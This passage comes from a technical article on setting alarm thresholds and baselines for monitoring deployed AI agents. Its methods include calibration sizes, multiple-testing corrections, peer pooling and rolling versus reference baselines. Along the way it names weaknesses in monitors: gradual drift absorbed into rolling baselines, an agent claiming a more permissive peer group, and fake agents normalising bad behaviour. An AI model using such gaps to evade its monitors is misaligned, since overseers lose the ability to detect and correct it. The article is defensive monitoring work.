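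Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticise the rule because repeating the procedure may well produce a higher limit. If two independent samples are the same size, the second has the higher maximum half the time. The 95% guarantee still holds, because it allows for this variation. However, the team should decide in advance how many runs to collect, because the guarantee no longer applies if the team keeps drawing new samples until the threshold looks convenient.

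### Several metrics at once

The arithmetic so far covers a single score. If the team monitors ten independent metrics and allows each a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that a normal run triggers at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The team would falsely flag about 38 of the customer-service agent's runs a day instead of four. Related metrics, such as conversation length and the number of tool calls, tend to trigger alarms on the same runs, so the real total would probably be lower.

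The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of metrics. Each of the ten metrics then gets 0.1%, and the total can't exceed 1% however the metrics are related. But a 0.1% rate with 95% confidence requires 2,995 runs, or 150 trading days for the trading agent.

Combining the metrics before ranking the runs needs far less data. For example, the team can use the runs that built the baseline to convert each metric to a common scale, then take the largest of the ten values as the run's score. The ten metrics then share one threshold, and 299 calibration runs are enough for a 1% rate. However, the most erratic metric tends to set the threshold for all the others. If order sizes vary widely, a moderate but meaningful change in the number of cancellations may never trigger an alarm. It makes sense to give a separate alarm to any metric whose failure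 would be especially serious, and to combine the rest.

Another approach controls the share of alarms that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *GridAnchor* uses, the team sorts a day's *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the last position *i* at which the p-value is at most *q* × *i*/*m*, where *q* is the share of false alarms it will accept, and flags the runs up to that position. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. The procedure needs more calibration runs when problems are rare. With 400 conversations and *q* set at 10%, a single bad conversation needs a p-value of at most 0.00025 to be flagged, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. If ten conversations are equally bad, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0025, and 399 runs are enough.

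A team may also want to know whether a batch of runs looks unusual as a whole, even if no single run does. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test, is unsafe here because all the p-values depend on the same calibration runs. If those runs happen to have low scores, every new run looks slightly suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculate that when samples are large and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of 20.5%. They also provide a correction.

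### Runs that resemble one another

Calibration runs provide less information if they are correlated. Suppose the customer-service agent's 400 conversations in one day come in ten batches of 40, each prompted by an event such as a late delivery, and scores within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for correlated peers, each batch provides as much information as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 8.2, independent conversations, and the whole day as much as about 82. The team would need 1,465 conversations, or nearly four days, to match 299 independent ones. This is only a rough guide for thresholds, because the formula applies to averages and the highest scores may be more or less clustered than the rest.

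The trading agent's decisions are more likely to resemble the ones just before them. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, correct for this by counting *n* runs as *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*) independent runs, where *ρ* is the correlation between one run and the next. They propose the correction as an optional setting for a test that compares groups of customers, but the same reasoning applies here. If *ρ* is 0.5, 299 decisions count as about 100 independent ones, and the trading agent needs 45 trading days instead of 15 to collect the equivalent of 299.

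No correction helps if the calibration period leaves out something that matters. The customer-service agent can supply 299 conversations in less than a day, but they include no weekend and perhaps no delivery problems. A sample of 30 conversations a day for two weeks would be a better basis for a threshold than all 400 from a single day.

### Thresholds for a batch of tool calls

Some features, such as the tool mix, can only be measured over a batch of calls. In the earlier example with three tools, refunds rose from 5% to 20% of the customer-service agent's calls, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.20 bits. Whether that is unusual depends on the number of calls in the batch.

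If *N* independent calls come from a known baseline with *k* categories, then 2*N* × ln 2 × the divergence in bits approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With three categories, this statistic exceeds 5.99 by chance 5% of the time. Dividing 5.99 by 2*N* × ln 2 gives a limit of about 4.32/*N* bits for the divergence. For 20 calls, the limit is 0.22 bits, so a divergence of 0.20 could be due to chance. For 200 calls, the limit is 0.02 bits, and the same divergence is almost ten times the limit.

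The approximation is rough for 20 calls, since the baseline predicts only one refund among them. The divergence test can also miss a change that matters. Four or more refunds in 20 calls would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time, so a test of refunds alone at the 5% level would have raised an alarm when the divergence test did not. The team has to choose the refund test beforehand, because something in any batch will look unusual in hindsight.

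The limit becomes too strict for very large batches. The customer-service agent makes about 2,000 tool calls a day, which gives a limit of 0.002 bits. A rise in the refund share from 5% to a little over 6% would exceed it, and ordinary days probably differ by more than that. The formula also doesn't account for the dependence between calls in the same conversation. Once the team has enough normal days, it can treat each day as a single run and rank the days by their divergence. This takes 19 days for a 5% false-alarm rate on average, or 59 days for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%.

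RiskGate, the monitoring system that Marín and Chaudhary propose, calculates its thresholds by simulation. One channel draws 5,000 artificial batches of 200 tool calls from the baseline shares and measures how far each batch diverges from the baseline. A second channel does the same for the outcomes of transactions, in batches of 300. RiskGate splits a total false-alarm rate of 1% equally between the two channels, so each channel's threshold is the divergence that 99.5% of its artificial batches stay below. Unlike the chi-square formula, the simulation remains accurate when some tools are rare.

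The simulation treats the baseline shares as exact, although they are estimates from a limited number of calls. In Marín and Chaudhary's worked example, the baseline comes from 100 past calls. A normal batch of 200 calls will differ from it because of chance variation in both the batch and the baseline, but the simulation includes only the variation in the batch. If *N* is the number of calls in the batch and *M* is the number in the baseline, the typical divergence is proportional to 1/*N* + 1/*M*. In this example, that is 1/200 + 1/100, three times what the simulation assumes.

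The method produces the most false alarms for agents with little history. For three categories and 200 calls, the simulated threshold should be about 0.04 bits. By the chi-square approximation, a normal agent with a 100-call baseline would exceed it about 17% of the time, instead of the intended 0.5%. The worked example uses a more lenient threshold of 0.085 bits, which would still produce false alarms about 2% of the time. With a 2,000-call baseline, the simulated threshold would produce false alarms about 0.8% of the time, close to the intended rate. Marín and Chaudhary illustrate their design with assumed figures and report no measured false-alarm rates.

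*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) avoids this mistake in its framework for AI agents at financial institutions. Its monitor converts each piece of reasoning an agent writes before acting into a list of 128 numbers that represents its meaning. The baseline is the average of these lists over a set of approved runs. The monitor then measures how much the average over the latest 100 runs differs in direction from the baseline.

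They set the threshold with a bootstrap, drawing repeated samples from the approved runs with replacement. Each repetition draws one sample as large as the baseline and another of 100 runs, then measures the distance between their averages. After 1,000 repetitions, they set the threshold at the distance exceeded by only the permitted share of pairs. The threshold therefore accounts for chance variation in both samples. Agents are grouped into three risk tiers, each with its own settings.

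| Tier | Minimum runs in the baseline | Permitted false-alarm rate per window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 500 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 1% |
| 3 (lowest risk) | 50 | 10% |

Narayanan and Nagaraj compare this with a simpler procedure that splits the 500 approved runs into halves and measures the distance between them. The simpler procedure flagged about 90% of normal tier 1 windows instead of 5%. The reciprocals of the sample sizes add up to 0.008 for two halves of 250 (1/250 + 1/250), but to 0.012 for the real comparison of 500 runs with 100 (1/500 + 1/100). This factor of 1.5 is enough to put nearly all normal windows above the lower threshold, because a distance calculated from 128 numbers varies little from sample to sample.

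The framework's own test is a simulation with 17 artificial agents and no language model. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning the simulation had altered and none of the ten others. The altered agents' distances were 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the test provides little evidence about subtle changes. It also doesn't confirm the false-alarm rates, because at those rates ten normal agents would produce only about 0.6 false alarms on average. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that correlated runs would make their thresholds too strict.

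The permitted false-alarm rates are also hard to justify by risk, because they are highest for the lowest-risk agents and lowest for the middle tier. The two-stage response is more convincing. If the distance is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times it, a person reviews a sample of runs. The agent is taken out of service only if the distance is larger or a flag stays unresolved for too long. A false alarm therefore usually takes up some of a reviewer's time but leaves the agent running.

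### Choosing an alarm rate

The right false-alarm rate depends on how much time reviewers have and how much harm a missed problem would do, so no formula can determine it. The steps below show one way to choose a rate, using invented figures for the customer-service agent.

1. Work out how many false alarms reviewers can handle. If a reviewer has an hour a day and each alarm takes ten minutes, the limit is six alarms. Keeping some time for real problems leaves four false alarms a day, or 1% of 400 conversations.
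2. Divide this budget among all the alarms. If refunds have their own alarm and the other metrics share one, each might get 0.5%.
3. Estimate how many alarms will be real. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a problem and the monitor catches half of these, there will be one real alarm every five days among about 20 false ones. Reviewers should know this in advance, because they may otherwise conclude that the monitor is broken.
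4. Compare the cost of more reviews with the cost of a miss. Suppose that doubling the rate to 2% would raise the share of problems caught from 50% to 60%. The team would catch one more problem every 25 days, at the price of 100 more false alarms, or 17 hours of work. That is too much to prevent a wrongly paid £45 refund but a bargain if it prevents a leak of 200 customers' records.
5. Check that there are enough calibration runs for the chosen rate, allowing for correlation. If not, accept a higher rate for now or have someone read everything.
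6. Write down the score, the calibration period and the threshold before the alarm goes live, then compare the number of alarms with the number expected.

The fourth step needs an estimate of how many problems the monitor catches at each rate, which only a test with known faults can provide. It also needs a realistic comparison of the harm done by false alarms and by missed problems. RiskGate adjusts its thresholds with a score that penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed problem, yet Marín and Chaudhary also write that missed fraud costs far more than blocking legitimate transactions. A team that used those default weights for fraud would be tuning its monitor to avoid the less costly error.

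If the false-alarm rate is set by reviewers' capacity, agents that run less often can have a higher rate. At four false alarms a day, the trading agent could have a rate of 20%, though alarms that delay trades would cause problems beyond the reviewers' time. At one a day, its rate would be 5%, and the 59 calibration runs would take three trading days. For 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the false-alarm rate, so the number of days is roughly 3 divided by the number of false alarms allowed per day, however often the agent runs.

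By the same arithmetic, an agent that runs once a month needs about three years of calibration if its owner will accept one false alarm a year, compared with 25 years for a 1% false alarm rate. Until then, someone can read all 12 runs a year, which takes less effort than maintaining a threshold.

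## Borrowing history from similar agents

Fifty runs are too few to set a 1% threshold for a new agent, but the company may already have thousands of runs from agents that do the same job. The company can ignore these and wait for more runs from the new agent, or treat the new agent as an average member of its peer group. It can also combine the two sources and give the agent's own runs more weight as they accumulate, which statisticians call partial pooling. Partial pooling usually gives the most accurate estimate, but it can hide a fault in the new agent if the peers are badly chosen.

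### How much weight each source gets

For an average or a share, the pooled estimate is

λ × own average + (1 − λ) × peer average, where λ = *n* / (*n* + κ)

Here *n* is the number of the agent's own runs, and κ (kappa) is the value of *n* at which both sources count equally. If κ is 170, an agent's own record gets half the weight after 170 runs and 90% after 1,530.

The right κ depends on how wrong each source is likely to be. Chance affects every run, so if a single run has variance σ², the agent's own average over *n* runs has variance σ²/*n*. The peer average can be wrong for this agent because agents differ, and τ² is the variance of their long-run averages. The most accurate combination weights each source by the reciprocal of its variance, which is *n*/σ² for the agent's own runs and 1/τ² for the peers. The agent's share of the total weight is then *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²), so κ = σ²/τ².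 If the peers closely resemble one another, τ² is small and κ is large, so the new agent needs many runs before its own average outweighs the peer average.

Each feature needs its own κ. In Barton and colleagues' newer trading fleet, stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. If the other 40% is variation within agents, κ is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7. An agent's first position then counts for more than the peer average, so there is little point in pooling a feature like this.

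### A new agent with five refunds

Suppose a company's customer-service agents give refunds in 4% of conversations on average, a lower rate than in the earlier examples. Their long-run rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If *μ* is the average rate, a conversation picked at random from the whole group has variance *μ*(1 − *μ*), which includes the differences between agents. Subtracting τ² leaves σ², so

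κ = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/τ² − 1 = (0.04 × 0.96)/0.015² − 1 ≈ 170

The table shows the typical error in estimating a new agent's long-run refund rate, in percentage points.

| Own conversations | Own runs only | Peer average only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 170 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

Pooling helps most in the first few hundred runs. An agent with 400 conversations a day passes that stage within a day or two. The trading agent makes 20 decisions a day, so if one of its features had the same κ, it would need eight and a half trading days to reach 170.

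Suppose the new agent gives refunds in 5 of its first 50 conversations. Its own rate is 10% and λ is 50/220, or 0.23, so the pooled estimate is 5.4%. This is the same as adding 170 imaginary conversations with 6.8 refunds to the agent's record: (5 + 6.8) / (50 + 170).

The forecast for the next 100 conversations is therefore 5.4 refunds. If the true rate were known to be exactly 5.4%, the number of refunds would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 2.3. But the rate is uncertain too. If a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown share, describes that uncertainty, the forecast is a beta-binomial distribution. For a batch of *m* conversations and a pooled rate *p*, its variance is

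*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*n* + κ + *m*) / (*n* + κ + 1)

With *m* = 100, this gives a standard deviation of 2.7.

The forecast also gives a threshold for the alarm. To keep false alarms to at most 1% of batches, the alarm should go off at 14 or more refunds in the next 100 conversations. The plain binomial would set the threshold at 12, which a normal agent with this record would reach in 2.3% of batches.

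The threshold tightens as the agent's own runs accumulate. The next table applies the same rule to a full day of 400 conversations, with the agent's own rate set to the peers' 4% so that only the uncertainty changes.

| Own conversations so far | Own refunds so far | Standard deviation of the forecast | Refunds in a day that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 37 |
| 400 | 16 | 5.1 | 30 |
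| 4,000 | 160 | 4.1 | 27 |

On its first day, the agent can give more than twice the expected 16 refunds without triggering an alarm. The forecast also treats conversations as independent once the rate is known. If late deliveries or faulty batches cause refunds to cluster, all three thresholds are too low.

The team should compare each batch with the forecast made before it, before adding the batch to the agent's record. By that test, the first 50 conversations are not alarming, because a normal agent from this group has a 7% chance of giving at least five refunds. But if the agent has a fault and continues at 10%, the pooled estimate will reach 9.8% after 4,000 conversations, and the excess will count as normal. So the team also needs to keep comparing the agent's long-run rate with its peers' rates alone. A rate of 10% is four standard deviations above the group's average, which justifies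 an investigation even if the agent has never changed.

### Estimating κ

The spread between peers has to be estimated from their records, which also vary by chance. If each peer has only 100 conversations, a true standard deviation of 1.5 points will look like about 2.5. Using 2.5 in the formula gives a κ of about 60 instead of 170. This can be corrected by subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce, here σ²/100, before calculating κ. With 1,000 conversations per peer, the observed standard deviation would be about 1.6 points and the correction would matter much less.

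The number of peers limits the accuracy of κ more than the number of runs does. Suppose the team knows each peer's rate exactly and finds a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points among 20 peers. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for κ runs from about 80 to 290. With five peers, it runs from about 20 to 470. Across that wider range, the estimate for the agent with five refunds in 50 conversations would fall from 8.3% at the low end to 4.6% at the high end. A team with five peers should therefore try several values of κ before relying on one.

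### Choosing the peers

Suppose the team instead borrows history from agents that handle complaints about faulty electronics and give refunds in 15% of conversations. With the same κ of 170, the pooled estimate for the new agent becomes 13.9%. Its own rate of 10% now looks low instead of high, and the alarm goes off at 25 refunds in the next 100 conversations instead of 14. An agent with a true refund rate of 10% would reach 14 refunds in about one in eight batches of 100, but would almost never reach 25.

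The error from using the wrong peer group shrinks slowly. If the peer average is 11 points too high, the pooled estimate is about 8.5 points too high after 50 conversations and still 3.3 points too high after 400. A team that isn't sure of the group can add a second starting assumption. For example, it could give 80% weight to the peer group and 20% to the assumption that any refund rate is equally likely, then update these weights by Bayes' rule. If the agent gave 16 refunds in its first 400 conversations, the weight on the peer group, which averages 15%, would fall below 1%. But this safeguard also needs enough data to work. After five refunds in 50 conversations, the weight on the wrong group would rise to 96%, because that result is quite ordinary for an agent from a group averaging 15%.

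A group can also be too broad. Yan and colleagues criticise intrusion detectors that treat all computer processes as one category, since a program that displays files and a web server do different things. They group processes by name, files by path and network connections by address and port. Their detector raises an alarm when a process, file or connection behaves like members of a different group, and the alarm can include that group's name to help the investigator. The same approach could reveal that a customer-service agent has started to behave like an agent that exports data.

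The first way to group agents is by purpose, tools and authority. A narrower group has a smaller τ² and a larger κ, so its history is more useful for a new member, but it also has fewer peers to estimate κ from.

### Tool mixes and RiskGate's fixed weights

The same method works for a tool mix if the team replaces the beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to several shares. The team multiplies each peer share by κ to get imaginary calls and adds them to the agent's real ones. Suppose the peers' calls are 70% lookups, 25% tickets and 5% refunds, and κ is 300. The imaginary calls are then 210 lookups, 75 tickets and 15 refunds. If the new agent's first 100 calls are 60 lookups, 20 tickets and 20 refunds, the pooled shares are 67.5% lookups, 23.75% tickets and 8.75% refunds.

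Pooling also solves part of the problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite when an agent uses a tool that is missing from its baseline. The pooled baseline gives a share above zero to every tool the peers have used, even if the new agent has never called it. Tools that no agent in the pool has used still have a share of zero and need a separate alert.

The Dirichlet distribution uses a single κ for every tool, which is a strong assumption. A κ of 300 implies that agents differ by about 1.3 points in a refund share of 5% and by 2.6 points in a lookup share of 70%. If lookup shares vary by 10 points, the right κ for them is only 20. A team can avoid this conflict by pooling costly tools separately.

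Marín and Chaudhary's monitoring system, RiskGate, uses the same weighting formula with a fixed κ of 500 for transaction outcomes and 300 for tool calls. It divides activity into segments by tool and customer tier and combines each segment's shares with those of all activity, rather than pooling an agent with its peers. A new segment therefore starts from the overall pattern.

Marín and Chaudhary call these values heuristic defaults. They set them at roughly one and a half to two times the number of events in each monitoring window, and recommend cross-validation on a deployment's own traffic. But the right value depends on how much segments differ, which has no direct connection to the length of a window. For an outcome with a 4% share, a κ of 500 is right only if segments differ by about 0.9 percentage points. If they differ by 1.5 points, the right κ is 170, and RiskGate's rule with a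 κ of 500 would give a segment with 170 events a quarter of the weight when it should get half.

Measuring an agent's history in conversations rather than tool calls avoids giving its early record too much weight. Calls in the same conversation resemble one another, and an agent that makes five calls per conversation reaches 300 calls after only 60 conversations.

A pooled baseline also makes it easy to correct RiskGate's simulated thresholds, which treat the baseline shares as exact. To correct them, the software draws a set of shares from the Dirichlet distribution for each artificial batch, then draws the calls from those shares. An agent with little history then gets a wider threshold, for the same reason that the beta-binomial forecast was wider than the binomial.

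### Peer groups in fraud detection and network security

In an early test of peer comparison on banks' records, Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007, *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*) compared each card account with the accounts that had behaved most like it in the past. They divided past transactions into eight periods and summarised each by the average amount, the number of transactions and the variety of merchants. Every midnight, they compared an account's last seven days with the same seven days for its 100 most similar active peers. Their distance measure accounted for how much each feature varied among the peers and how the features varied together.

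The data covered about 4,000 accounts over four months, and 6% of the accounts suffered fraud in the last month. Weston and colleagues also used all other accounts as the peer group, to check whether the method only found accounts that were unusual for the whole population. They concluded that close peers helped detect frauds that did not stand out from the population.

They also dealt with peers that are victims of fraud, which can make fraud look normal. Each day, they kept only the 75% of each peer group's members that were closest to their own peers. Because some accounts have no good peers, they also measured how closely each group had followed its account over time. A company could do the same with agents, and stop comparing an agent with a group that does not follow it.

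This test excluded new accounts, since every account had more than 80 transactions and three months without fraud. Weston and colleagues point out that group membership can also come from known facts, such as employees' job descriptions. A new agent has no past behaviour to compare with that of other agents, so its peer group has to be based on such facts at first.

Some models of computer networks use degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes one called Poisson factorisation, which gives every user and every computer a list of scores and uses them to predict how often a given user will connect to a given computer. Users with similar scores are in effect peers. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard, 2020) describes a version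 that adds known categories of users and computers, and it outperformed the standard model. Known categories should be especially useful for a newcomer with no connections to learn from. For an agent, they could include its purpose, model and tools.

In *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022) tested peer groups on 7,504 employees of one company. They counted how many different machines each employee signed in to per hour, built baselines from 20 days of data and counted alerts over the next seven days. A count triggered an alert if it was above the range in which the model expected 99% of values to fall.

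| Baseline | Share of observations that raised an alert |
|---|---|
| All employees together | 1.10% |
| All employees together, by hour and weekday | 0.70% |
| Groups from personnel records, by hour, weekday and login method | 0.60% |
| Groups from past sign-ins, by hour, weekday and login method | 0.57% |
| The same groups, with partial pooling of the login-method effects | 0.57% |

Accounting for the hour and weekday was enough for most of the reduction in alerts, without any peer groups. Groups based on past sign-ins produced about 130 fewer alerts in the week than groups based on personnel records, out of roughly 2,600. Partial pooling slightly improved a measure of how well the model should predict new data, but it did not change the alert rate. One likely reason is that Hawryluk and colleagues set a wide spread between groups in advance instead of estimating it, so the groups had little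 influence on one another.

The study is weaker evidence about new agents than its subject suggests. Hawryluk and colleagues present it as relevant to the cold start, but they excluded employees with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days. Their model pooled login-method effects across groups and did not combine one employee's record with the group's. They did not know which sign-ins were attacks, so fewer alerts could mean more missed attacks. Securonix, which sells security monitoring software, funded the research.

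### Ranking runs from several agents

Conformal p-values, which rank a new run among calibration runs, are another way to use peers' history. But pooling 1,000 runs from each of 20 peers does not produce 20,000 exchangeable runs, because runs from the same agent resemble one another. A new agent with slightly longer conversations could repeatedly exceed the threshold.

Ranking can allow for this if the agents are exchangeable, meaning that the new agent could equally well have been any of the peers. Each peer then counts as one unit, however many runs it has. With *g* peers, the p-value for one run of the new agent is

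p = (1 + *S*) / (*g* + 1)

For each peer, the team calculates the share of runs that score at least as high as the new run, then adds up these shares to get *S*. With 20 peers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, even if each peer has a million runs. A 1% false-alarm rate would require 99 peers.

Even then, the rate is an average over agents as well as runs. At 5%, one new agent in 20 could raise an alarm on every run while the other 19 raised none. A team about to deploy a single agent would find a limit on that agent's own rate more useful. To get one, the team can find, for each peer, the score that 1% of its runs exceed, and use the highest of these scores as the new agent's threshold. With 19 exchangeable peers, there is a 95% chance that the new agent will exceed this threshold on at most 1% of its runs. Each peer needs enough runs to measure its score well, and the most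 erratic peer sets the threshold for every new agent.

The new agent's first runs can tighten that threshold. This is a form of few-shot learning, which means learning a new task from a handful of examples. Here the agent is in effect the new task, and its first 50 runs are the examples. The procedure below uses partial pooling for the first guess and conformal ranking to correct it.

1. Use one set of peers to build a pooling rule that turns 50 runs into a provisional threshold.
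2. Apply the rule to the first 50 runs of each of 19 other peers.
3. For each of these 19 peers, find how far the provisional threshold would have to move for exactly 1% of its later runs to exceed it.
4. Apply the rule to the new agent's first 50 runs and add the largest of the 19 corrections.

There is again a 95% chance that this threshold is high enough for the new agent. If 50 runs predict an agent's later behaviour well, the corrections will be small and the threshold can be much closer to the agent's normal scores. The guarantee doesn't hold if the new agent runs on a newer model than all the peers, because the agent is then not exchangeable with them.

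### Signed groups and portable baselines

A company may want to borrow history from agents that another organisation runs, or move an agent without losing its baseline. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a common format for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The latest version found, 01, is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. Its only author works at CyberSecAI Ltd, and the IETF's page for the April version listed it as an individual submission with no publication stream, so it is one company's proposal and not a standard.

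In the draft, a peer group is a list of agents with a stated purpose, a period of validity and the digital signature of a recognised authority. The signature prevents an agent from claiming membership of a group with a more permissive baseline. If an agent that normally gives refunds in 4% of conversations could join a group whose baseline is 15%, it could hide a large increase in refunds. Signed membership also makes it harder for an attacker to create many fake agents that make bad behaviour look typical. The parties have to agree separately on which authorities to trust.

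When an agent moves to a new environment, its old host can send a signed baseline that identifies the agent or peer group and has an expiry date. The proposed record includes the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the cost per task and how concentrated payments are among recipients. Sharif's draft still does not specify the exact format of the record, so two companies could follow it and be unable to read each other's baselines.

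The minimum record also leaves out how many runs it summarises. Without that number, the recipient cannot calculate λ or tell a baseline of 50 conversations from one of 50,000. For a peer group, the recipient needs the spread between members to calculate κ. The draft allows extra fields, so companies that exchange baselines should add both. The draft includes agreement with peers in each event's score but lets every implementation choose the weight.

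A signature confirms who issued a record, but the recorded behaviour may still be a poor guide to how the agent will behave in a new deployment. A customer-service agent that moves from a clothing shop to an airline will meet different customers and use different tools. Its old baseline is a starting point with an unknown τ², much like the history of a single peer. The team can estimate τ² if other agents have made the same move. Otherwise, it should give the imported history the weight of only a few runs.

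### Too few peers, or peers with the same fault

With only one peer, the team cannot calculate the spread between agents and has to guess it. If it guesses 4 percentage points for the refund rate, κ is 23, and an agent with five refunds in 50 conversations has an estimated refund rate of 8.1%. A small κ limits the error from a badly chosen peer group, but lets the agent's own early faults into the baseline faster. For an agent with 400 conversations a day, it may be simpler to skip the peers and have a language model read every conversation for the first few days.

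The average of three peers is uncertain, so the variance in the formula for κ becomes τ² × (1 + 1/3), which reduces κ from 170 to about 127. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about τ². If a broader group of agents has a similar spread in the same feature, the team can take the spread from that group and the average from the three close peers.

A shared fault is harder to handle. Suppose a faulty model has doubled every peer's refund rate to 8%, while their rates still differ by 1.5 points. The formula then gives a κ of about 326, because a rate near 8% varies more from run to run. The estimate for the new agent is 8.3%, so its 10% looks normal. Excluding the peers that differ most from the others, as Weston and colleagues did, would not help because the faulty agents resemble one another. Sharif describes peer comparison as an independent reference that resists the gradual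 manipulation of one agent's baseline, but it is independent only if the same fault does not affect the peers.

The best protection is to use peer history from a period that someone has reviewed, and to include agents on different models. If 20 peers run on two models, the team can compare the averages for each model before pooling them. If the gap is large, the new agent's baseline should draw mainly on peers that run the same model. But if the new agent runs on a third model, the team has only two models from which to estimate how much models differ, so the estimate will be very uncertain.

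### Checking that pooling helps

The company can test pooling on agents it already has by treating each one in turn as new.

1. Leave one peer out, and estimate the average and κ from the others.
2. Take the first 50 runs of the peer that was left out, and forecast its next 100 from its own runs, from the other peers and from both together.
3. Record the probability that each forecast gave to the number of refunds that actually occurred, and take its logarithm.
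4. Repeat this for every peer and compare the three averages. The best method has the highest average.

The logarithm penalises confident but wrong forecasts, so the test checks a forecast's width as well as its centre. The own-runs forecast also has to allow for its uncertainty, for instance by starting with all rates equally likely. Otherwise, an agent with no refunds in 50 conversations would get a forecast refund rate of zero, and a single refund would make the score infinitely bad.

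If pooling does better for 12 of 15 peers, the result is unlikely to be luck, since a method with no real advantage would do that well less than 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the peers are independent, which they may not be if they run on a few shared models. In that case, the team should also leave out all the agents on one model at a time, which imitates the arrival of an agent on a new model. Pooling may do worse than the alternative in this test even if it did better in the first.

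The team can repeat the test with different values of κ and with 200, 400 or 4,000 starting runs to find out when an agent's own record is enough. In the refund example, pooling has almost no advantage after 4,000 conversations, which the customer-service agent reaches in ten days. From then on, the team can forecast from the agent's own runs and use the peer group only for comparison.

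## Updating a baseline as the agent changes

A baseline describes an agent over one period, but the agent's customers, instructions and model change afterwards. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. Updating the baseline continuously avoids this, but a fault that grows slowly can then become part of the baseline.

Suppose the customer-service agent pays 40 refunds a day, and this number grows by 1% a day. The daily count is never more than about 16% above the mean of the previous 30 days, because that mean grows too. After 70 days, the agent pays 80 refunds a day and the 30-day mean is 69. The gap of 11 refunds is only 1.4 times the standard deviation of the daily count, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would rarely go off. But 80 refunds is more than six standard deviations above the original 40.

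### Keeping two baselines

The usual remedy is to keep a rolling baseline, which the software recalculates from recent activity, and a reference baseline, which stays fixed until someone changes it. Sharif requires both in his proposed standard. He recommends 24 hours for the rolling baseline and 90 days for the reference, and treats a large gap between them as a warning in itself.

If today's activity is unusual compared with both the reference and rolling baselines, something has probably changed suddenly. If it is unusual only compared with the reference baseline, the change was gradual, or it happened some time ago and the rolling baseline now includes it. If it is unusual only compared with the rolling baseline, the agent may have returned to its old behaviour, for instance because someone reversed an update.

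Sharif's draft leaves open whether the 90-day window moves. If it does, activity that grows by 1% a day will settle at about 52% above the 90-day mean and stay there, however long the growth continues. The baseline should therefore use a window with fixed dates.

AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline. After that, it suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. A short window discards an old version's behaviour sooner, but it also makes gradual change harder to detect. Activity that grows by 1% a day is only 4% above the mean of the previous seven days. The agents that change most often therefore have the greatest need for a fixed reference, which AWS's advice does not include.

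Both recommendations use calendar time, which suits busy agents better than slow ones. The trading agent makes only about one trade in 24 hours and about 75 in 90 days. It makes more sense to define its rolling baseline by a number of runs, such as the last 300 decisions, which cover 15 trading days.

The team also needs a rule for which runs enter the rolling baseline. It should hold back any run with an open alarm until someone has reviewed it, and add the run only if it turns out to be normal.

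### Drift without an update

An agent might also drift when nobody changes it, for example because its memory fills with old material or because it copies its own earlier mistakes. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 multi-agent workflows and used the first 20 interactions of each as its baseline. A stability index combined 12 measures, including tool choice, tool order and how often people had to intervene, with 1 meaning perfectly stable. Rath calculated the index over windows of 50 interactions and set an alarm to go off when it stayed below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

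The index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows that had fallen below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures depend on the assumptions in the simulation, so they do not show whether, or how fast, real agents drift. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless present the 73 interactions as observed data when arguing that agents can break a limit within hundreds of operations. Rath reports no false-alarm rate for workflows without drift, which matters because a baseline of 20 interactions is very uncertain.

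The proposed causes suggest where to look. A trading agent that keeps notes from one day to the next can accumulate mistakes in this way, but the customer-service agent cannot if every conversation starts with a new instance and an empty memory. The trading agent's team could record how many runs have passed since someone last cleared the memory, and compare runs at similar points. If the agent's behaviour changes, rerunning the test cases with an empty memory would show whether the notes are responsible.

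### Changes the team knows about

Many changes in behaviour follow from a deliberate update. *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) suggests three checks for telling these changes from a security problem. A change caused by an update should match a logged deployment, leave the agent's other behaviour the same, and keep its use of computing resources within the usual range. Hirschberg is a founder of ARMO, which sells monitoring software, and gives invented scenarios instead of test results.

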